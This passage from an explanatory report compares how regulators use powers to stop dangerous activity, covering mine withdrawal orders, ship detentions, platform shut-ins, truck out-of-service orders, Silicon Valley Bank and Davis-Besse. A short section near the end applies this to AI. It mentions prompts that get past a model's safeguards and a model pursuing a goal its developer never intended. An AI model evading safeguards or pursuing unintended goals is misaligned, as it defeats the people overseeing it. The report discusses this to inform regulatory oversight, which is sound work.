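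The notice, which Ogletree Deakins calls MSHA's "nuclear option", greatly increases an operator's risk of withdrawal orders. In the 2006–2010 data used by Yorio and colleagues, the average mine received about four significant and substantial citations a year but only 0.4 withdrawal orders. If each of those citations had brought an order, the average mine would have received roughly ten times as many orders, and a mine with a bad enough record to get a notice would probably have received far more.

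The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2010) concluded that in 32 years MSHA had never successfully used its power over mines with a pattern of violations. It examined the power after an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. A computer error had left that mine off MSHA's list of mines with a potential pattern of violations.

MSHA had created many of the obstacles itself. Safety+Health's *MSHA’s pattern-of-violations program not working* reports that the agency took 13 years to finalise its rules, under which a violation counted only after the operator had exhausted its appeals. By contesting violations, a mine could therefore keep them out of the count for years and delay MSHA's strongest response to repeated violations, although it generally still had to make repairs during an appeal. ISHN's *MSHA’s Main* reports that the backlog of contested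 citations and orders had reached about 89,000 by the end of 2010.

Some MSHA districts also had arbitrary limits on how many mines they would monitor for a potential pattern of violations. The Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General later told the Senate that 10 mines may have escaped monitoring for reasons unrelated to their safety. MSHA dropped the limits once the auditors raised the problem.

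MSHA's *Pattern of Violations* (2013) let the agency count citations and orders as soon as inspectors issued them, instead of waiting for appeals. It also abolished the preliminary warning that had given operators time to improve their numbers before receiving a notice. These changes made escalation faster without giving inspectors any new type of order.

MSHA expected the reform to prevent nearly 1,800 non-fatal injuries over ten years, or about 180 a year, according to Goodwin's *A Victory for American Coal Miners* (2013). The mines that Yorio and colleagues studied reported about 7,800 injuries a year in 2006–2010, so this would be a fairly modest reduction of a little over 2%.

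The agency later made much bolder claims. In 2014 its head, Joseph Main, called the reforms "a game changer" (Department of Labor, *MSHA chief*). MSHA's screening flagged 53 mines for a possible notice in 2010 and one in 2015 (The Synergist, *MSHA Credits Reforms for Limiting “Chronic Violations”*, 2015). In 2016 it flagged none of more than 13,000 mines (Claims Journal, *MSHA Reports No Mines Eligible for a Pattern of Violations Notice*, 2016).

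Those figures count mines that met MSHA's criteria, not injuries. Some operators probably cleaned up their mines to avoid a notice, which is the purpose of the power. But a mine can also stop meeting the criteria because it closes or cuts production, and American coal mining shrank considerably over this period.

MSHA did report injury figures for a related programme of "impact inspections", extra visits to mines that worried it. ISHN gives the results for mines that received an impact inspection between September 2010 and September 2013 and at least one follow-up:

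- violations per inspection hour fell by 19%
- significant and substantial violations fell by 26%
- unwarrantable failures fell by 52%
- the rate of injuries that cost working time fell by 13%

### How much of the improvement was luck?

If an agency selects mines for their bad injury records, those records will usually improve even if the agency does nothing. A mine's record in any year reflects both how dangerous the mine is and how lucky it was. The worst records tend to belong to mines that were both dangerous and unlucky, and the bad luck usually doesn't last. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

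Suppose 900 ordinary mines average four injuries a year each, and 100 dangerous ones average eight each. Each mine's yearly count varies randomly around its average, following a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of independent events). The regulator inspects every mine that had ten or more injuries last year.

| | Ordinary mines | Dangerous mines | All selected mines |
|---|---|---|---|
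| Number selected | 7 | 28 | 36 |
| Expected injuries per mine next year, with no enforcement | 4 | 8 | 7.2 |

The selected mines averaged 11.3 injuries in the year that got them selected and 7.2 the next year, a fall of 36%, although nobody had changed anything. The regulator targeted well, since about four in five of the mines it chose really were dangerous, but it would be wrong for it to take credit for the improvement.

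Regression to the mean could easily have produced MSHA's 13% fall in injury rates. The biggest fall MSHA listed was in unwarrantable failures, which are much rarer than ordinary violations. Regression to the mean could explain that too, because rare events vary more from year to year relative to their average. But a real deterrent effect could produce the same pattern, since operators facing more scrutiny would presumably fix their most blatant violations first.

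Yorio and colleagues studied the whole industry and found that, in most versions of their model, each additional injury at a mine in one year predicted up to about 4% fewer injuries the next year. This is consistent with regression to the mean. They suggest that injuries may prompt managers to pay more attention to safety, and both explanations could be true. Injuries were also falling generally, from an average of 0.81 reported per mine per year in 2003–2005 to 0.67 in 2006–2010, so a before-and-after comparison would have shown some improvement almost anywhere.

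The reforms may have worked, but MSHA's figures can't separate their effect from luck and the general trend. A better test would compare mines that barely met the screening criteria with mines that barely missed them, much as Johnson did with OSHA's $40,000 threshold. But even the worst year had only 53 flagged mines, so such a study could detect only a very large effect.

### Why immediate orders are so hard to study

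Almost all of this research measures inspections, citations or fines. Mischke and colleagues looked for studies of warnings, closures and prosecutions, and found none good enough to use. Kniesner and Leeth's study included closure orders but combined them with fines. In the Ontario trial, inspectors could issue orders, but the researchers randomised only the inspections, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the orders.

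Researchers are unlikely to run a trial that randomly decides whether inspectors close a dangerous scaffold, but they could use the differences between inspectors instead. Some inspectors issue orders readily, while others prefer to talk. If a regulator assigned inspectors to sites more or less at random, researchers could compare injury rates at sites that got a strict inspector with rates at similar sites that got a lenient one. The main difficulty is that strict inspectors probably differ in other ways, such as how thoroughly they look.

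Such a study could show whether companies behave better in the years after an order, but it would struggle to detect the accidents that orders prevent while they are in force. Suppose that each of the roughly 1,200 prohibition notices HSE issues in a year has a 1% chance of preventing a death. The notices would then save about 12 lives a year, an excellent result given that each takes a day of an inspector's time and delays a builder by perhaps a week. But at 99 out of every 100 sites, nobody would have died anyway, so a researcher with a sample of a few hundred notices would probably be unable to distinguish this effect from no effect.

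## Ships, trucks and offshore platforms held until repaired

Immediate orders should be easier to study on ships, trucks and oil platforms than in factories or on building sites. When an inspector finds a serious fault, the ship stays in port, the truck stays at the roadside or the platform stops producing until someone repairs the fault. Inspectors also tend to see the same ship or platform again, so researchers can check what happened next. But most of the results are for inspections as a whole, not for the orders alone. The clearest attempt to isolate the effect of holding a ship mostly found no sign that it prevented later accidents.

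### Ships in port

The country that registers a ship, its flag state, is mainly responsible for making sure it is safe. Because some flag states do this badly, countries also inspect foreign ships that call at their ports, a system known as port state control. Eight North Sea states began coordinating their inspections in 1978, and by 2010 nine regional agreements covered almost all maritime countries (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010, *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections*).

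Inspectors record each failure to meet international rules as a deficiency, and they can detain a ship if its deficiencies pose a clear hazard to safety, health or the environment. They normally hold the ship until they have checked the repairs, but may let it sail to a repair yard elsewhere if nobody can do the work locally. In the Indian Ocean region, inspectors detained ships in 8.4% of the 42,071 inspections between 2002 and 2009.

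The most encouraging result comes from Sweden. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) used 4,080 records from 1996 to 2001, including 874 repeat inspections, and found 63% fewer deficiencies at a ship's next inspection.

That is a much bigger effect than any study of workplaces has found, but it is a fall in deficiencies rather than accidents. It also covers all inspected ships, whether or not inspectors detained them. Some of the fall is probably regression to the mean. The Indian Ocean data show the same effect in the opposite direction, since about half of the bulk carriers with no deficiencies at one inspection had at least one at the next. Some of those ships had presumably deteriorated, but a clean result must also depend partly on luck and on the inspector.

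Ships that never return can also skew the comparison, because they drop out of it. An owner who expects trouble in Sweden can send a bad ship to other ports. If the worst ships are the most likely to leave, inspections will look more effective than they are.

Repairs may also not last. Mejia and colleagues studied 28,330 cases in which they knew the result of the ship's previous inspection. If inspectors had found a problem with safety or fire equipment last time, the chance of finding another was about 17 percentage points higher. Overall, 36% of these ships had such a problem. Structural defects and poor working conditions recurred to a similar extent. Fire and safety problems were even more persistent on ships over 25 years old, and the researchers think this is because old ships cost more to fix.

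These figures suggest that many owners repair what the inspector lists without changing how they maintain the ship. They don't show that inspections failed. A badly maintained ship could have ten defects at one visit and four at the next, a big improvement even if some of the four were of the same kind as before.

### From deficiencies to casualties

Linking inspections to casualties, the shipping industry's term for accidents, is harder. Mejia and colleagues attribute this to poor accident data, the difficulty of matching an accident's cause to an earlier inspection, and the lack of any record of accidents that inspections prevented.

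Knapp and Franses (2007), in *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections*, used logistic regression, which estimates how different factors change the probability of an event, to study how inspections affect ship casualties. They could measure an effect on very serious casualties, but not on serious or less serious ones. This is a little surprising, since very serious casualties are the rarest and should be the hardest to study. Perhaps a ship's condition affects the risk of sinking more than the risk of a minor collision, or perhaps owners report sinkings more reliably.

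In *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections*, Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij (2011) estimated that an inspection saves $70,000 to $190,000 in incident costs on average. They combined records of more than half a million ship arrivals with insurance values for the ships, their cargo and their liability for pollution and other damage. The median saving was only $20,000 to $45,000, so a minority of ships must account for much of the benefit. Savings were higher for older and larger ships.

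In *Quantification and analysis of risk exposure in the maritime industry*, Knapp (2020) estimated that inspections worldwide avert losses equal to 25% to 40% of the total value at risk from shipping incidents each year. When the pandemic reduced inspections in 2020, the losses averted fell by an estimated 6% to 11%. These figures are more relevant than a count of deficiencies because they estimate harm. However, they depend on a statistical model of how many accidents the inspected ships would have had without inspections, and a modest error in that model could change the estimated losses averted a lot.

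Knapp and Franses (2008), in *Econometric analysis to differentiate effects of various ship safety inspections*, estimated the effect of detention separately from the effects of other parts of an inspection. In most cases detention did not significantly reduce the probability of a casualty, which is the most important and most disappointing result for immediate orders.

Selection could be hiding a real benefit of detention, as it could with withdrawal orders in mines. Suppose an ordinary ship has a 1% chance of an accident in a year and a ship bad enough to detain has a 2% chance. If repairs lower that to 1.5%, detention has prevented a quarter of the accidents those ships would have had. But detained ships would still have 50% more accidents than ordinary ones, so a simple comparison would make detention look harmful. Researchers can adjust for a ship's age, type and number of deficiencies,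 but inspectors see problems on board that the database doesn't record. A partial adjustment could easily leave an estimate close to zero even if detention works.

Knapp and Franses blame poor coordination instead. Port authorities and private inspectors didn't trust each other's work, so a ship could go through several inspections in a short period, and the later ones could achieve little. They recommend reviewing how authorities release ships from detention and increasing cooperation between regions in checking that owners correct deficiencies. Both explanations could be right. But if ships were leaving detention with temporary repairs, the problem would be the release conditions, and detaining ships faster wouldn't help.

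Inspectors may also be choosing the wrong ships. According to Mejia and colleagues, port authorities have usually treated a "vessel at risk" as one they are likely to detain, which isn't necessarily one that is likely to have an accident. Heij, Bijwaard and Knapp (2011) studied over 400,000 ship arrivals and found that taking casualty risk into account could improve safety considerably. Heij and Knapp (2020), in *Shipping inspections, detentions, and incidents*, recommended concentrating on ships with a high risk of both detention and accident. That seems sensible, because an inspector can't order repairs on a ship that is likely to have an accident but has nothing visibly wrong with it.

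### Offshore platforms and the weather

Inspectors of oil and gas platforms in the Gulf of Mexico have three main sanctions. A warning orders the operator to deal with a problem. A component shut-in stops the operator from using a faulty piece of equipment and may interrupt production. A facility shut-in stops all production on the platform until a follow-up inspection confirms that the operator has fixed the problem. A facility shut-in can cost a large platform more than $900,000 a day.

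The regulator's checklist specifies which sanction inspectors should use. For pollution, they issue a warning if the operator has already found and fixed the cause. If one component is still leaking, they shut in that component, and if more than one is leaking, they shut in the platform. An inspector can therefore impose the most severe sanction on a first visit, without a prior warning.

Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2016), in *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence*, studied what happens when the regulator sends an extra inspector to an offshore platform. In a draft revised in 2015, 7.5% of platforms had an incident such as a spill, fire or injury in the year after a visit by one inspector, compared with 14.6% after a visit by three. The extra inspectors presumably didn't cause the additional incidents, since the regulator may send bigger teams to platforms it is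 worried about.

The researchers avoided this problem by using the weather. Inspectors travel by helicopter, and their office plans each day's visits before it knows exactly where they can fly. When high winds prevent flights to part of the district, inspectors due to go there join colleagues visiting platforms elsewhere. Those platforms then get a bigger team for reasons unrelated to their safety.

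This works best in a large district, where the weather can be bad in one place and fine in another. The researchers therefore used 2,008 inspections from the Lake Jackson district between October 2003, when the district took over a neighbouring area, and September 2010. They measured how much the wind speed varied between five buoys at 8 a.m. and used this to predict team size. The wind on the previous day, the next day or the same date a year earlier didn't predict team size, which supports their explanation.

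| Outcome | Average per inspection | Change with one more inspector, simple comparison | Change with one more inspector, using weather | 95% confidence interval for the weather estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 0.46 | +0.05 | +0.18 | −1.27 to +1.63 |
| Component shut-ins | 0.48 | +0.21 | +0.52 | −0.70 to +1.73 |
| Facility shut-ins | 0.03 | +0.03 | +0.25 | +0.02 to +0.48 |
| Incidents within six months | 0.06 | +0.01 | −0.15 | −0.38 to +0.09 |
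| Incidents within a year | 0.11 | 0.00 | −0.12 | −0.51 to +0.27 |

The "simple comparison" adjusts for the characteristics of platforms, operators and inspectors but doesn't use the weather. The confidence intervals are calculated from the standard errors in the draft.

An extra inspector led to about 0.25 more facility shut-ins per inspection, compared with an average of 0.03. The true effect may well be smaller, since the interval reaches almost to zero. The estimate seems to be large partly because very uneven winds produced more teams of three, and the third inspector made more difference than the second.

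Larger teams may notice more. An inspector working alone has to go through the paperwork and also watch the operator test the safety devices, whereas a team can divide the work. Teams may also be harder to pressure. Platform staff reportedly made remarks such as "there goes my bonus" to discourage inspectors from recording violations. If noticing more were the whole explanation, warnings should also have risen, but the estimate for warnings is too imprecise to show whether they did.

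The outcome measured here is harm rather than paperwork, but the evidence that it fell is weak. Both weather estimates suggest fewer incidents, but neither is statistically significant. The six-month figure can't be taken literally, because it implies that an extra inspector prevents more than twice as many incidents as the average platform has. Muehlenbachs and colleagues think inspections probably do have a deterrent effect that their sample was too small to detect. That may be right, but the data are also compatible with no effect or a modest increase in incidents.

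Operators also report their own incidents, so a strict inspection could prompt them to report more, which would hide some of the benefit. Even a clear fall in incidents wouldn't have proved that shut-ins caused it. The weather changed the number of inspectors, and a bigger team may make a platform safer in other ways, such as by finding faults that the operator fixes on the spot.

### Trucks at the roadside

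American roadside inspectors must put a truck out of service if its mechanical condition or its load is likely to cause a crash or a breakdown. Nobody may drive it until the repairs are complete. Inspectors can also put drivers out of service, for example when they have been driving too long without rest.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the US truck safety regulator, used to publish very precise estimates of what roadside inspections achieved. Horton, Segev and Meltzer (2017), in *FMCSA Safety Program Effectiveness Measurement*, reported that about 3.5 million inspections in the 2013 fiscal year prevented 13,919 crashes and saved 448 lives. Nobody observed those crashes not happening. The figures come from multiplying four numbers for each group of violations:

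$$\text{crashes prevented} = N \times r \times d \times k$$

$N$ is the number of inspections that found the violation, $r$ is the crash risk it adds per day of driving, $d$ is how many days a repair lasts and $k$ is the share of violations that companies correct. If inspectors found worn brakes on 10,000 trucks, each with an added risk of one crash per 100,000 days of driving, and companies repaired 70% of them for 50 days, the model's estimate would be 3.5 crashes prevented. If the repairs lasted 100 days, the estimate would be seven.

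Some of these inputs are based on evidence. Research for the agency found that companies corrected only about 70% of vehicle maintenance violations in the time allowed, and the model accounts for this. The evidence for the crash risk is much weaker. The model estimates it by comparing violations found in inspections after crashes with those found in ordinary inspections. Gruberg, an agency statistician, points out in the presentation *CIEM/RIEM Update* (2023) that inspections after a crash can miss speeding and some brake violations. They also include crashes in which the truck driver wasn't at fault. For behaviour such as texting, the agency had no good figures on how common it was among drivers who didn't crash. The agency stopped producing the estimates after 2013 because of concerns about the method.

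Selection may bias this model in the opposite direction from the Swedish ship study. If inspectors stop the trucks that look worst, violations will be more common in ordinary inspections than in normal traffic. The difference between crashed trucks and the rest will then look too small, so the model will underestimate the danger of each violation.

More seriously, the model treats every violation found as evidence of success. If the threat of being put out of service persuaded companies to maintain their brakes, inspectors would find fewer bad brakes and the model's estimate of prevented crashes would fall. For 2013, the model estimated that roadside inspections prevented 5.98 crashes per 1,000 inspections in Wisconsin and 2.12 in Nevada, but Wisconsin may have had better inspectors or worse trucks. The model also combines out-of-service orders with minor violations, so it can't show what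 the orders alone achieved.

The agency has a second model, which uses actual crash rates. It compares trucking companies in the year before and the year after an investigation or warning letter, and subtracts the change at a comparison group. Gruberg gives the estimated reductions for 2019:

| Company's fleet | Estimated reduction in crash rate |
|---|---|
| 1–5 vehicles | 50.3% |
| 6–20 vehicles | 34.1% |
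| 21–100 vehicles | 18.7% |
| More than 100 vehicles | 1.6% |

Regression to the mean would produce this pattern. A company with three trucks has no crashes in most years, so a single crash gives it a terrible record that will almost certainly improve. A company with 500 trucks has a much steadier crash rate. The comparison group removes this bias only if its members had been equally unlucky. However, only 9.6% of the smallest companies that received a full on-site investigation in 2015 were over the agency's threshold for crashes, so most were probably investigated for other reasons. Small companies may also have more safety problems to fix. Some real benefit seems likely, but it would be extraordinary for a mixture of investigations and warning letters to halve the crash rate.

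### Which of these conditions apply to AI

Holding a ship or a truck is practical because an inspector can often see the fault or test for it on the spot, mechanics know how to repair it, and somebody can check the repair. On a platform, an inspector can test whether a safety valve trips at the right pressure. The owner also can't use the asset elsewhere while it is held. A ship detained in Mumbai, for example, can't carry cargo out of Rotterdam.

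Some AI failures are like the valve. If users have found a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, a regulator can try it, order the developer to restrict the model, and try the prompt again after the fix. Repeat inspections should be easier than at sea, because testers don't have to travel offshore and can run the same test thousands of times. The model also doesn't deteriorate between inspections, although the developer may update it.

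A valve that passes its test will probably work in an emergency, but a model that refuses one harmful prompt may still answer a slightly different one. For a model that pursues a goal its developer never intended, there may be no agreed test and no known repair. A regulator could still hold that model, but it would be like detaining a ship without being able to tell the owner what was wrong with it or how to get it released.

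Holding a model is also harder than holding a ship. If a company runs the model on its own servers, a regulator can easily check that the public can no longer use it, but needs access to the company's systems to check that its staff have stopped too. If the developer has published the weights, anyone with enough computing power can keep running a copy, and an order to the developer won't stop them.

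## Why regulators with strong powers often act late

Regulators that can stop a dangerous activity often wait until after an accident. MSHA, for example, went 32 years without successfully using its power over mines with a pattern of violations. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 and the discovery of a hole in a reactor lid at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 2002 are better documented, because investigators could read the regulators' drafts and question their staff. Nobody holds an inquiry when waiting turns out well, so these cases are more useful for explaining why regulators delay than for estimating how often delay is a mistake.

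### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology start-ups and invested much of the money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. The bank announced on 8 March 2023 that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

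The bank's main federal supervisor was the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its examiners usually start with written findings. A "matter requiring attention" gives the bank a time frame for fixing a problem, while a "matter requiring immediate attention" covers serious problems that it must fix quickly. If the bank responds inadequately, supervisors can take informal enforcement action, such as a memorandum of understanding in which the bank commits to specific corrections. Formal action, such as a cease-and-desist order or a fine, comes after that. A bank that ignores even a matter requiring immediate attention faces no penalty until supervisors take a further step.

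SVB had 31 of these findings open when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision. The review lists them individually, and they fall into these groups:

| Subject | Open findings | Marked for immediate attention |
|---|---|---|
| IT, data and cybersecurity | 13 | 5 |
| Liquidity (having enough cash to meet withdrawals) | 6 | 2 |
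| Board, internal audit and risk management | 3 | 3 |
| Capital planning and lending | 3 | 0 |
| Vendors and other third parties | 2 | 2 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 | 0 |
| Interest rate risk | 1 | 0 |
| Trust services | 1 | 0 |

The oldest of the 12 "immediate" findings was 33 months old. Only seven of the 31 were specifically about liquidity or interest rates, the financial weaknesses that brought down the bank. Examiners noticed problems with interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but didn't issue a finding about it until November 2022.

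Escalation was just as slow. In autumn 2021, a new team of supervisors considered rating the bank's governance as deficient. According to the Federal Reserve, they and their colleagues decided they didn't yet have enough support for a downgrade, because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. The downgrade came in August 2022. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, that rating creates a presumption in favour of informal enforcement action, so supervisors began drafting a memorandum of understanding. They delayed it partly to see whether upcoming examinations would give them more to include. More than seven months later they still hadn't delivered it, and the last draft is dated the day the bank closed.

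The review (Federal Reserve, 2023) called this approach "too deliberative" and too focused on accumulating evidence and reaching consensus. Staff told the reviewers that since 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher burden of proof. In 2021, staff warned SVB to expect a memorandum about its IT, then dropped it because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it. Scheduled supervision hours at SVB fell by over 40% between 2017 and 2020, while the bank was growing rapidly. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, introduced the review and made improving "the speed, force, and agility of supervision" the first priority.

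A witness disputed this diagnosis in testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023). He argued that supervisors had been "plenty assertive", but about compliance processes instead of the risks that destroyed the bank. The list of findings partly supports his argument, since nearly twice as many were about IT as about liquidity and interest rates combined. But supervisors were also slow to act on the liquidity problems they had found. Six liquidity findings had been open for 16 months when the bank failed.

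Delivering the memorandum promptly in August 2022 probably wouldn't have saved SVB. The draft covered the boards, risk management, IT, liquidity, third parties and internal audit, but didn't list interest rate risk separately, and the bonds had already lost much of their value. An instruction in 2021 to buy shorter-term bonds would have been far more useful, but supervisors would have had to recognise the danger while the bank still looked healthy.

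### The 2026 rule on bank examiners' findings

Two other US bank regulators have since acted on the complaint about process. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks. They proposed a joint rule in October 2025 and finalised it in August 2026, to take effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026).

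The OCC and FDIC rule defines an "unsafe or unsound practice", one of the main legal grounds for formal action against a bank. The practice must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have already materially harmed the bank's finances or be likely, if it continues, to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Cooley's *FDIC, OCC Redefine ‘Unsafe or Unsound Practices’ and Raise Bar for MRAs* (2026) describes a stricter standard for examiners' findings too, which puts material financial risks ahead of policies, process and documentation. Examiners will have to connect each finding to objective facts and a material financial risk, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The FDIC is reviewing its outstanding findings and will close those it doesn't convert to the new standard. The Federal Reserve didn't join the rule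 but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

These standards might have removed some of the IT findings at SVB and left examiners more time for its bonds. But they also raise the burden of proof, which the Federal Reserve, in its review, blamed for much of the delay. In 2021 interest rates were close to zero and deposits were growing rapidly. An examiner objecting to the bond portfolio would have had to show that it was likely to cause material harm, and the bank could have replied that it was making money.

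Process findings aren't always a distraction either. In mines, Yorio and colleagues found that citations for inadequate safety plans predicted larger drops in injuries than ordinary citations did. After SVB failed, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found in *Bank Supervision* (November 2024) that the Federal Reserve's lack of enforceable standards on governance and risk management may have delayed stronger action. An examiner with the power to order SVB's board to fix its risk management in 2021 could have done so without predicting interest rates.

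### Davis-Besse

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) got much closer to issuing an order against Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2001, the operator of another plant found cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid of its reactor vessel. If a tube cracked most of the way around, it could shoot out of the lid and let the cooling water escape. In August the NRC asked the operators of vulnerable plants to inspect their tubes by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. An inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to refuel the reactor.

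GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reports that the NRC knew all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked tubes and leaks, and that a FirstEnergy manager agreed Davis-Besse probably had them too. In September, NRC staff concluded that the plant met only one of five safety principles. On 21 November they sent the commissioners a draft order to shut it down.

At the end of the month, the NRC told FirstEnergy about the draft order and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day, FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, lower the reactor's temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling by hand if a tube failed. The NRC accepted within days. One NRC official considered measures such as the lower temperature "window dressing", and the agency later learned that the operator would also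 be doing other jobs.

The plant shut down in February as agreed. On 7 March, FirstEnergy found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. Boric acid in the leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained, and it had bulged and showed signs of cracking. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted. The plant stayed closed for two years.

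NRC officials had relied partly on a risk estimate. They put the chance of a tube failure causing a serious loss of coolant at 1 in 50 per year, and the chance that such an accident would damage the core at 1 in 370:

$$\frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{370} = \frac{1}{18{,}500} \text{ per year}$$

This increase would roughly double the plant's normal estimated risk of core damage, and was more than five times the increase at which NRC guidance generally rejects a change to a plant's licence. For the seven extra weeks, the NRC calculated a risk of about 1 in 200,000, ten times the limit in its guidance for relaxing a plant's technical rules. Officials told GAO that the risk was acceptable because it was temporary and they had allowed higher risks elsewhere. The true risk was higher than the NRC calculated because the calculation left out corrosion.

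The NRC's Inspector General concluded that the agency had let Davis-Besse run until February "in large part" to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, called the findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003) pointed out that the staff had unanimously agreed that running until February posed no significant safety concern. The cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted. He thought it was unfair to judge the staff by the hole in the reactor vessel head, because they hadn't known about it.

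The agreement was weaker than Meserve suggested. Steve Long, an NRC staff member who took part, wrote to the commissioners that in the first show of hands the managers had opposed the order and the review staff had supported it. Everyone then agreed that a tube was unlikely to shoot out before 16 February, but Long didn't think this meant there was no significant safety concern.

Meserve was right that the staff's prediction about the cracks was reasonable. But the case for shutting down was that nobody had properly inspected the lid, and an inspection can find problems that nobody predicted. After years of corrosion, the draft order would have brought the discovery forward by only about seven weeks. Those weeks could still have mattered a great deal, since nobody knew how long the lining would hold.

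### Why officials wait

An official who orders a stoppage has to justify the visible harm it does, while one who waits usually escapes blame. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a hazard is real, and that a real hazard would cause a disaster in the next few weeks one time in 100. Waiting carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, while ordering a stoppage carries a 90% chance of finding nothing and facing an angry company. Even if a disaster would bring the official 500 times as much blame as a needless stoppage, waiting is better for the official's career, because its expected blame is 0.5, compared with 0.9 for a stoppage. But if the disaster would harm the public 10,000 times as much as the stoppage, waiting does ten times as much harm on average.

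The company also bears the cost of a stoppage immediately and can calculate it exactly. Even honest regulators can give that cost too much weight. The NRC had an official goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on plant owners, and Federal Reserve staff felt similar pressure. Meserve insisted that the NRC considered cost only after it was satisfied about safety. That rule is hard to apply when the safety judgement is uncertain, because an official who knows what a shutdown would cost may ask for a little more evidence before recommending one.

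GAO thought the NRC's standard of proof had created a "Catch-22". The NRC believed it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown for breaking the leakage rule, but it couldn't get that proof without shutting the plant down. The Inspector General's December 2002 report had accused the NRC of demanding absolute proof. Meserve denied this, writing that the staff had focused on maintaining reasonable assurance of public safety and that an order on that basis didn't require absolute proof. If he was right, the NRC could have acted without proof of a leak, which makes the delay harder to excuse. British prohibition notices avoid this problem because they don't require a breach. The NRC also had no guidance on when to shut down a plant, and it rejected GAO's recommendation to write some.

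A regulator that has judged a company favourably can be slow to change its mind. The NRC considered FirstEnergy a "good performer", so it inspected the company's Davis-Besse plant less and asked fewer questions. At SVB, the satisfactory rating from 2021 made a downgrade harder to justify. Each regulator had dealt with its company for years, and admitting that the company had become dangerous meant admitting that its own assessments had been wrong. Long familiarity can have this effect without any misconduct, and the Federal Reserve's review found no evidence of unethical behaviour by SVB's supervisors.

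Some powers are also too drastic for companies to believe that the regulator will use them. A public order against a bank can frighten depositors into the run that the regulator wants to prevent. Suspending an AI model that hospitals and businesses rely on could create a similar problem. A threat can still be useful, and the draft order persuaded FirstEnergy to shut down six weeks earlier than it wanted. But a company that expects the regulator to avoid ordering a shutdown can offer just enough to give the regulator an excuse not to order one.

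Adding milder powers wouldn't necessarily solve this. The Federal Reserve had a full range of sanctions, but in seven months it failed to issue even an informal memorandum to Silicon Valley Bank. Supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which was responsible for the bank, usually sought agreement from staff in Washington, who also graded their performance. British workplace inspectors avoid that sort of delay because they can sign orders alone. AI regulators will probably find it harder to give one person that power, because the stakes are higher and few officials understand the models well enough to use it.

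### Prompt corrective action

Congress tried to take some of these decisions out of regulators' hands after hundreds of savings institutions failed in the 1980s. A 1991 law created prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what a bank would have left for its shareholders after paying its debts, so it is the cushion that absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. The rules use several ratios. This simplified version shows the main one, which compares shareholders' equity with the bank's assets, weighted by how risky they are:

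| Category | Capital ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | At least 6.5% | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4.5% to 6.5% | Limits on some kinds of deposit |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4.5% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | The regulator must impose further measures, such as making the bank sell shares or replace directors |
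| Critically undercapitalised | Equity of 2% or less of total assets, unweighted | The regulator must normally close the bank or take control of it within 90 days |

Regulators keep some discretion, especially over which measures to choose, but they can't keep waiting for more evidence. The company knows in advance what will happen at each level, which should make the threat more credible.

The first big test was the financial crisis that began in 2007, and the results were disappointing. More than 300 banks failed by 2011, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of almost $60 billion. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that every bank that had gone through the process since 2008 and then failed cost the fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that hadn't gone through it.

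That comparison leaves out banks that recovered and banks that raised capital early to stay above the thresholds, so it doesn't prove that the rule was useless. Regulators told GAO that the rule encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. But the rule was supposed to make failures cheap by catching them early, and it clearly didn't do that.

The main reason is that a bank's reported capital falls well after its assets lose value. A bank with $100 of bonds, $92 of deposits and $8 of capital couldn't repay all its depositors if interest rates rose and its bonds were now worth $90. But accounting rules can let it value bonds it intends to hold until they mature at roughly what it paid, so its reported capital stays at $8 until it has to sell them. Bad loans cause a similar delay, because a bank may not record the loss until long after the borrower gets into trouble.

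SVB's parent company had a capital ratio of 12% at the end of 2022, ten weeks before the bank failed, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). That was above the average for banks of its size and well over twice the level at which the rule starts to force action on a bank.

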